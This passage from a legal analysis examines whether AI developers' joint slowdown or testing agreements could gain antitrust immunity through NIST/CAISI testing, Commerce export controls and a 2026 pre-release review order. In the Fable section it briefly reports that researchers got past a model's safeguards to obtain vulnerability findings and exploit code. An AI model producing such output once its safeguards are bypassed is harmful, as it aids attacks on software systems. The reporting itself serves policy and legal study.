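A defendant could point out that NIST may take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish its statutory purposes, and that it may sign contracts on whatever terms its director considers appropriate. But the contracts must also serve those purposes, which are mainly research, measurement and voluntary standards. To accept the defendant's argument, a judge would have to find a power to license products in the general language of a statute that sets up a laboratory. Congress also told NIST to help industry achieve "more rapid commercialization" of products based on new discoveries, and an agreement among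 companies to improve their models more slowly would do the opposite.

The general statute also contains a prohibition that applies only to work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. In that work, NIST may not require companies to design products in a particular way, and no agency may use information that companies share for it to regulate them. A lawyer should not cite this as a general ban on AI regulation by NIST. The reason NIST cannot control AI releases is that Congress never gave it the power.

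Lawmakers sometimes give NIST's voluntary standards legal force. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures increasingly point AI companies to frameworks such as NIST's. A state can give the framework legal weight, but it cannot make NIST a federal regulator. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to follow NIST's framework when they use AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Even if it passed, the bill would give NIST no power over developers.

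### How a testing agreement works

The center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the center had renegotiated the earlier ones. The center therefore has agreements with the makers of all four chatbots in the *Buist* case. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

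Developers give CAISI access to their models, often before release. They frequently supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, because a finished model may refuse a dangerous request and evaluators want to know what it could do if someone got past the refusal.

**Testing.** The evaluators examine capabilities and risks relevant to national security, in classified settings if necessary. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can also test a model after release.

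When evaluators find a problem, they report it, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements." In 2025 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and both companies then made improvements, according to NIST (2025).

If CAISI finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the developer can fix the problem, delay the model, or release it anyway. Releasing it might anger officials, and another agency might have the power to respond, but the company would not violate either of NIST's statutes. The May announcement describes no step at which CAISI clears or rejects a model.

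A developer could still have promised more in its contract. A Commerce spokesperson called the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "MOUs," or memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Agencies often use that label for documents with few binding promises, but a lawyer should read the agreement itself. There may now be less public information about the agreements. In an August letter, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements.

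Even a binding promise to delay a release would not give CAISI regulatory authority, because CAISI would be enforcing a contract that the company chose to sign. In *Otter Tail*, the electric utility case, the Supreme Court warned judges to hesitate before finding immunity when companies' relationships rest "in the first instance" on business judgment and not on regulatory coercion. The testing agreements are also between each developer and the government, while a plaintiff like those in *Buist* objects to an agreement among developers. A company's contract with CAISI neither creates nor approves that agreement.

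### The insurer that followed a federal plan

The closest precedent comes from health care. National Gerimedical, a private hospital that opened in the Kansas City area in 1978, wanted to join the insurer Blue Cross as a participating hospital. Blue Cross paid participating hospitals the full cost of covered care. For care at other hospitals, it paid only 80% and sent the money to the patient. Every other acute-care hospital in its area was a participant.

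Blue Cross turned the hospital down because the local planning agency had not approved its construction. The agency was a federally funded private nonprofit that worked under a 1974 act of Congress meant to prevent wasteful investment in health care. It had decided that the area had too many hospital beds and announced that it would approve no more, so National Gerimedical never applied. The hospital sued Blue Cross under the Sherman Act, alleging a conspiracy with the planners.

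Two lower courts found Blue Cross immune, reasoning that the planning act would fail if companies that helped carry out the plans faced antitrust suits. In *National Gerimedical v. Blue Cross* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the insurer's conduct was "neither compelled nor approved" by any regulator. The planners could only give advice. They had not formally asked Blue Cross to refuse the hospital, and the Court added that even a formal request would have been only advisory. Granting immunity would have given the planners' advice more force than Congress intended.

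The statute supported this reading. Congress had required the planners' approval for spending under certain federal programs, which showed that it knew how to give their decisions legal force. It had also provided for state agencies that could stop construction, but Missouri had not set one up yet. Blue Cross relied mainly on a general instruction that planners seek help from private companies. In the U.S. Supreme Court argument transcript for *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross of Kansas City*, the hospital's lawyer dismissed the basis for immunity as "28 fairly general words."

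Blue Cross could also cite a Senate report that found that health care did not respond to ordinary market forces. The Court thought this argument had some force, but it refused to exempt everything that private companies did in response to planners' recommendations. The Court noted that Congress had amended the act in 1979 to favor competition where competition could help.

CAISI resembles the Kansas City planners in the way that mattered most, because it can advise companies but cannot command them. If CAISI found one model dangerous and several developers held back their models as a result, they would be enforcing its advice much as Blue Cross enforced the planners' advice. Good motives would not help them, because the Court refused Blue Cross immunity even though it accepted that Blue Cross may have had the highest motives.

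In some respects an AI company's position is worse. The Kansas City planners had at least found that the market as a whole had too many beds. CAISI evaluates individual models, and nobody has pointed to a CAISI finding that the industry as a whole is improving too fast. The 1974 act also set up planning bodies at three levels of government, some with real power. NIST's AI provision sets up no comparable system and contains no congressional finding that competition works badly in AI.

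The company's position is better than Blue Cross's in other respects. CAISI is a government office, while the planning agency was a private corporation. The developers deal directly with CAISI under signed agreements, which Blue Cross did not have with the planners. Blue Cross had also shut out a hospital that ignored the planners, whereas developers who share a testing method may not be excluding anyone. That difference matters because the Court left room for some cooperation that government planners had asked for.

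### The argument that liability would defeat cooperation

The best argument for immunity starts from a footnote in *National Gerimedical*. The Court suggested that immunity might be necessary where a planning agency had "expressly advocated" cost-saving cooperation among hospitals and other providers. It quoted a 1978 statement by Representative Rogers that Congress had wanted to protect providers who voluntarily worked with the planners, and that the act could not work otherwise. The federal government opposed immunity for Blue Cross but told the Court that some activities under the act had to be immune.

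An AI company could argue that Congress and the executive branch have made a similar request. Congress told NIST to develop voluntary standards with industry and to write guidance on voluntary data sharing. CAISI invites developers to submit their models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the president announced September's voluntary accord after meeting executives from rival companies at the White House. The company could add that companies will stop accepting such invitations if doing so exposes them to treble damages.

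Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, makes the economic part of this argument in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). Like Felstead, Abbott warns that companies unsure of the law will abandon useful joint projects. AI developers may need shared methods for testing, simulating attacks and reporting incidents, and Abbott thinks such work usually helps competition.

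The argument for immunity is weakest for the testing that CAISI actually does. A developer that submits its own model to a government laboratory is not making an agreement with a rival, so it faces little risk under Section 1. The center completed its 40-odd evaluations without any known grant of immunity, so it is hard to claim that NIST's statute cannot work without immunity.

A shared testing protocol gives the companies a better case, since rivals would actually be agreeing with each other. If CAISI had publicly recommended the protocol, the companies could argue that the footnote described their kind of cooperation. But the Court wrote only that immunity "may be" necessary for such cooperation, and it was discussing an act that told planners to seek private help in carrying out their plans. NIST's duty to support voluntary standards is weaker. Companies can also defend a protocol under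 the rule of reason, and Abbott asks for that approach along with safe harbors. Congress has already given standards bodies some express protection, and a judge may take that as a reason not to infer more.

The argument does not cover a promise to improve more slowly. Abbott would deny safe harbor to naked agreements on output. The footnote would help only if CAISI had expressly advocated the slowdown, and there is no public sign that it has. The September accord does not help either, because the president asked for "tremendous self-policing," according to ABC News, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The White House review set up under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that its terms were still unpublished in September.

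A brief from the government could help show that lawsuits were disrupting CAISI's work. The companies should not count on getting one, since in October the administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging."

### Results of the checklist

The immunity claim fails on the question of regulatory authority for both a shared testing protocol and an agreement to slow down. On some of the other questions, the claim is stronger for the protocol. The table assumes that CAISI has expressly recommended the protocol.

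| Question | Shared testing protocol | Agreement to improve models more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct | Rivals agree to run the same safety tests | Rivals agree to limit how fast their models improve |
| 2. Governing statute | NIST's AI provision covers work on testing standards and does not mention antitrust | Neither NIST provision governs the pace of development |
| 3. Regulatory authority | Fails: NIST can recommend the protocol but cannot require, forbid or approve it | Fails: NIST has no power over the agreement |
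| 4. Active exercise | Fails: CAISI's tests and advice are real work, but they do not use a power to regulate | Fails: no public record shows that CAISI reviewed such an agreement |
| 5. Core activity | Passes: testing methods are central to NIST's work on AI | Fails: Congress told NIST to help products reach the market faster |
| 6. Conflict | Weak: lawsuits might discourage some joint work, but no NIST order would clash with a court's | Fails: a company can cooperate fully with CAISI and still compete on speed |
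| 7. Scope of immunity | At most the protocol itself, if a court extended the *National Gerimedical* footnote to AI | None |

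## Checking Commerce's export controls and reporting duties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department forbid a company to hand over its technology, a power NIST lacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the act, and in June 2026 Commerce used it to force two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. The act is a stronger starting point for an immunity claim than CAISI's testing, because Congress granted the power and the government has used it against a frontier developer. But the act governs who may receive technology, while the *Buist* plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement about how fast companies will improve it.

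### What counts as an export

Congress passed the act as part of that year's defense bill. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within a foreign country. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations, which it can change without seeking public comment first.

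Export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Green card holders are not foreign persons under this rule, but a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is. An AI company might therefore need a license before showing that engineer its model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that outsiders would need to run their own copy.

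It is much less clear that a foreign customer who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer sees only an answer, not the weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

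### Letters to single companies

BIS controls many items through a public list that applies to every exporter. It can also inform one company by letter that certain exports now need a license. The requirement in such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, and other companies may never learn of it. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

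BIS can also send a letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July.

### The current rules on chips and model weights

For chips, BIS has mostly relied on published rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to export certain advanced AI chips to China and Macau and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United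 States must also test the chips.

A second rule took effect on November 19. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the bureau uses for chips. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers if the exporter files reports.

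Model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS created entry 4E091 for them in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted the entry. BIS could still try to control a particular company's weights by letter.

### How Commerce took Fable and Mythos offline

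On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable before the release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had approved the release.

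Then officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this minor because weaker public models could do the same. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said, according to Rozenshtein's summary, that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

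On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice," Anthropic had to apply for a license before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The instruction also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

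Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company's other models would remain available.

Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk but did not explain how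 Fable or Mythos would help those users.

Commerce lifted its controls in two steps. In a June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. His explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, relied on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

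The June 30 letter linked the withdrawal to promises by Anthropic. According to DW, the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that Anthropic would disclose malicious activity involving either model and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested the filter.

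### Whether Commerce had the power

Anthropic obeyed the June 12 letter, but that does not show that Congress had given Commerce the power to send it.

Commerce treated a foreign customer's access to a model as a transfer of the model. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will likely defend this by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. On that theory, access gradually transfers the technology. The theory is hard to accept because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

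Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. This would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute. Congress may also have doubted that existing law covered remote access. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to it.

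No court is known to have settled the question. On June 23, a customer called Legion LegalTech asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

The June executive order on frontier models did not give Commerce this power either. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the government's classified tests. A defendant that relied on the June 12 action would have to defend the government's broad reading of export law before reaching the antitrust question.

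### What remains undisclosed

On June 18, two House members from each party sent Lutnick 12 questions about the action. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations, the facts behind the alleged military-intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

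Kessler answered a few of these questions in July. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He added that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that CAISI handles such work. When asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the action, he replied only that "it wasn't based on a phone call."

The government has not published its technical assessment, the standard it used to lift the controls, or the protocols for future releases. It is also unknown whether BIS has sent similar letters to other developers. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, criticizes the government for settling the matter in private talks, without public standards or a clear way to appeal. The secrecy would also be a problem for a defendant claiming immunity, who would have no public record comparable to that of the SEC's decisions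 in *Gordon*.

The protocols could matter most, because they might mention other companies. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It also promised to work with its rivals and the government on a shared security standard. If Commerce had made either project a condition for lifting the controls, the companies could argue that an antitrust suit against the project would interfere with an export decision. The reported conditions do not require either project, and Anthropic calls the shared standard voluntary.

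### Results of the checklist

The export program helps a defendant most when the agreement is about exports. The table therefore compares the alleged slowdown with a hypothetical agreement among rivals on which foreign customers to bar from using their most dangerous models.

The act mentions antitrust only in its provisions on foreign boycotts, which preserve antitrust law. The licensing provisions contain no similar clause. Plaintiffs could argue that Congress never meant any part of the act to limit antitrust law, while defendants could argue that Congress would have repeated the clause if it had wanted to preserve antitrust law for licensing too. Neither argument is strong enough to settle the question.

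| Question | Agreement on which foreign customers to refuse | Agreement to improve models more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct | Rivals withhold dangerous models from the same foreign customers | Rivals limit how fast their models improve |
| 2. Governing statute | The Export Control Reform Act governs exports to those customers | The act does not govern the pace of development |
| 3. Regulatory authority | Partial: BIS can license or forbid each company's exports, but its power over remote access is doubtful and it does not approve agreements between rivals | Fails: BIS has no power to set or approve a common pace |
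| 4. Active exercise | Partial: Commerce restricted one company's models, but no public record shows that it reviewed a joint refusal | Fails: no public record shows that BIS reviewed such an agreement |
| 5. Core activity | Passes: foreign access to sensitive technology is central to the act | Fails: the act is about transfers of technology |
| 6. Conflict | Weak: a court could forbid the agreement without ordering anyone to make an illegal export | Fails: a company can obey every export rule and still compete on speed |
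| 7. Scope of immunity | At most, joint steps that a BIS license requires | None |

### Whether power over distribution is power over output

A defendant could object that this comparison separates exports from output too sharply. For 18 days in June, the public could not use Fable. The defendant would argue that an agency that can cause this already controls how much frontier AI reaches the market, so an agreement to hold models back concerns something the agency regulates.

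The objection has some force, but Commerce ordered less than Anthropic ended up doing. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Commerce also did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger model, although the ban on foreign employees' access could have made that harder. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting restriction on foreign employees would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the researchers they need. Export controls can therefore slow research, but this does not give BIS authority to choose how fast an industry should improve. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

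The act's instructions to Commerce also make the act a poor basis for an agreed slowdown. When the government identifies emerging technologies to control, it must consider how the controls would affect their development in the United States. The January chip rule reflects a similar concern for domestic supply.

Even a real power over output would not necessarily protect an agreement about output, just as the power over rates did not protect an agreement about rates in *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad*. If BIS sent all four *Buist* defendants the letter that Anthropic received, each would need a license to serve foreign users, and none would join a conspiracy by obeying. But if the four then promised each other not to train stronger models for a year, BIS would have neither ordered nor reviewed that agreement.

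In *Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963), by contrast, the agency had power over the challenged arrangement itself. The Justice Department accused Pan American and the shipping company W. R. Grace of dividing South American air routes with their jointly owned airline. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, had to consider competition in doing so, and could order airlines to stop unfair methods of competition. The Court called the conduct in the complaint "precise ingredients of the Board's authority." BIS has no comparable role in dividing the AI market among developers.

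An agency's approval may not confer antitrust immunity even when the agency reviewed the exact transaction. In the 1950s, the Federal Communications Commission let NBC, a subsidiary of RCA, trade its Cleveland stations for Westinghouse's Philadelphia stations. The Justice Department later sued, alleging that NBC had used its power as a network to force Westinghouse to agree. In *United States v. RCA* (1959), the Supreme Court let the suit proceed because Congress had not given the commission power to decide antitrust questions. Commerce's approval of Fable's return is a weaker basis for immunity because it concerned one company's safeguards.

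A defendant would have a stronger claim to immunity if BIS used licenses to require cooperation among rivals. BIS already makes independent testing a condition of some chip exports. It might someday license foreign access to a model only if the developer follows a safety protocol that its rivals also follow. An antitrust injunction against that protocol could then conflict with the license by preventing the developer from meeting its condition. The developer would still have to show that the act allows such a condition, and the immunity would cover only the protocol.

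### The reporting rule that never took effect

The Biden administration had tried to learn more about frontier models by requiring developers to report on them. In October 2023, it directed Commerce, through Executive Order 14110, to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Developers of the largest models were to report their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of safety tests. In January 2024, the White House said that Commerce had begun to compel the reports.

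BIS proposed a standing rule in September 2024. It would have applied to companies with either of the following, or with plans for one in the next six months:

- A training run using more than 10²⁶ computational operations.
- A computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the second threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to reach the first threshold. Companies above either threshold would have notified BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

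President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. BIS never issued a final rule, so its proposal created no duty to report. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes Biden's requirements as small compared with what the Trump administration has since assembled. That comparison depends largely on the government's later role in model releases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

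As of early December 2026, no publicly known federal rule required frontier developers in general to report their training runs or safety tests. Some narrower duties exist, such as the reports exporters must file to use the exception for American buyers in the November chip rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote that rule and directed BIS to issue it. Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity, but the public accounts do not establish whether the promise is legally binding. Private letters could impose other duties, so a company's lawyer should check its correspondence with BIS.

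Commerce could propose a general reporting rule again without a new executive order, if it still has the necessary power under the Defense Production Act. Congress renews much of that act for limited periods, so a lawyer should check which provisions are in force.

### Why a duty to report does not authorize the conduct

Even a binding reporting rule would do little for an immunity claim. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report many large mergers to the antitrust agencies before completing them, but it specifies that the government may still challenge a merger later, even if it took no action after the filing. Complying with the reporting rule therefore doesn't make the merger legal.

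The 2024 proposal would have given BIS even less control over the conduct companies reported. BIS could have asked how a company trained a model and what its safety tests found, but the rule would not have let it approve or stop the training. The rule also focused on each company's own work, so BIS might never have learned that several companies had agreed to slow down. Even if a company had volunteered that information, BIS could not have used the rule to authorize or forbid the agreement.

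An agency that can only collect information makes no decision about conduct when it receives a report. This distinguishes it from the SEC in *NASD*, a case a defendant might cite. There, the SEC had the power to limit restrictions that the funds had disclosed, and its silence about them supported immunity.

A reporting duty would not conflict with antitrust law either, because a company can make its plans independently and still report them accurately. Reports showing that several rivals had cut their planned training in the same quarter could even help plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies submit, so plaintiffs might have to seek the same facts from the companies.

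## Checking the 2026 pre-release review of frontier models

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a review of the most capable AI models before their release. Within weeks, White House officials had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new model. No other federal program comes as close to controlling when a frontier model reaches the public, so the review would give a defendant better evidence than CAISI's advice or a duty to file reports. But the review rests on an executive order, and the government has not named a statute that authorizes it.

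### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks purportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing. The draft had a 90-day review window, which the version Trump signed on June 2 shortened to a maximum of 30 days.

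The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409. Its third section creates the review, which works in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
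3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, not before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. In theory, a developer and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

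The Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) share responsibility for designing the review. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on agencies' existing funds.

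The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate to find software flaws and release patches. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, the clearinghouse depends on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The nonprofit adds that those protections cover information sharing and do not authorize the clearinghouse itself; they have even less to do with when companies release their models.

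Participation in both programs is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its third section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order does not mention antitrust or competition. It tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law," which includes the Sherman Act. Like many executive orders, it also disclaims creating any right or benefit that a party could enforce against the United States or "any other person." A defendant could answer that it is raising immunity as a defense, not enforcing a right. Still, it would be claiming a legal benefit from an order meant to rule out such benefits.

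### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

The agencies had until August 1 to design the review, but in late June the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like." Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who discussed the model with Sam Altman on June 24, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

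OpenAI agreed to this informal request to delay or narrow a model's release. On June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default," but said it saw a limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability." That explanation describes a business judgment made under pressure and does not mention a legal duty.

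CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them, Smillie reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026).

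A White House official disputed that the government had given any permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." Antitrust plaintiffs would quote that statement, because if the decision belonged entirely to OpenAI, the government made no decision that a court could interfere with. The SEC once took a similar position on the fixed commissions in *Gordon*.

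### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework for the review. The official would not describe its contents, and reportedly said that just because they were unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone." The next day, White House staff went over the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details.

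People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of what the framework contains. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It does not cover developers of open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

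The limits on employees' access could matter to a slowdown case if they apply to a developer's own researchers. Developers now use their best models to build new ones, so the review could briefly slow work on the next model. That would bring the government closer to regulating the pace of development than an export license does. But the reported limits last only for one review of one company's model, and the developer accepts them voluntarily.

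Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It later narrowed its request to four categories, including records identifying the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the withheld records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 and a May draft of the executive order with a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers about authorities. The government may therefore have a theory about the legal basis, but no defendant can cite it yet.

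### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Critics with very different politics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but thinks the steps together did. The June 12 action against Anthropic is central to this argument because it showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request.

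Londoño, at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse in some ways than formal licensing because it lacks public standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that in June even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute referred to "this behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

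These critics are mostly right about how much influence officials have. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." A company that depends on federal goodwill may find a polite request hard to refuse. There is less evidence that officials control every release. The public record contains one forced withdrawal and one negotiated delay, and outsiders cannot tell how often companies have said no.

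A defendant could use the criticism to argue for immunity. If officials really do decide when a frontier model comes out, the release date is a government decision, and an agreement among developers to wait concerns something the government already regulates. The exchanges in *Gordon* won without a formal SEC order. Here, officials limited GPT-5.6's first customers, tested the model and talked with OpenAI while it made changes. Punishing developers for waiting together might push them to release models sooner than national security officials wanted. Jurors would also have to guess whether a delay came from a private bargain or from the White House, and fear of a wrong guess might make companies less willing to cooperate with the next request.

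This argument is stronger than one based on CAISI's testing or the export controls, because it concerns release dates and has a recent example. It would deserve serious consideration if Congress had passed a statute giving officials this role.

### Why an executive order is not enough

The critics' own views undercut the immunity argument. Conner complains that the president took control "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress." Just Security observes that the order invokes no statute and that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise finds that the government cannot force companies to hand over their models under the order unless it turns to a power such as the Defense Production Act. A defendant who adopts the licensing argument would therefore have evidence that officials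 exercise power over releases, but several of the experts it draws on think Congress never granted that power.

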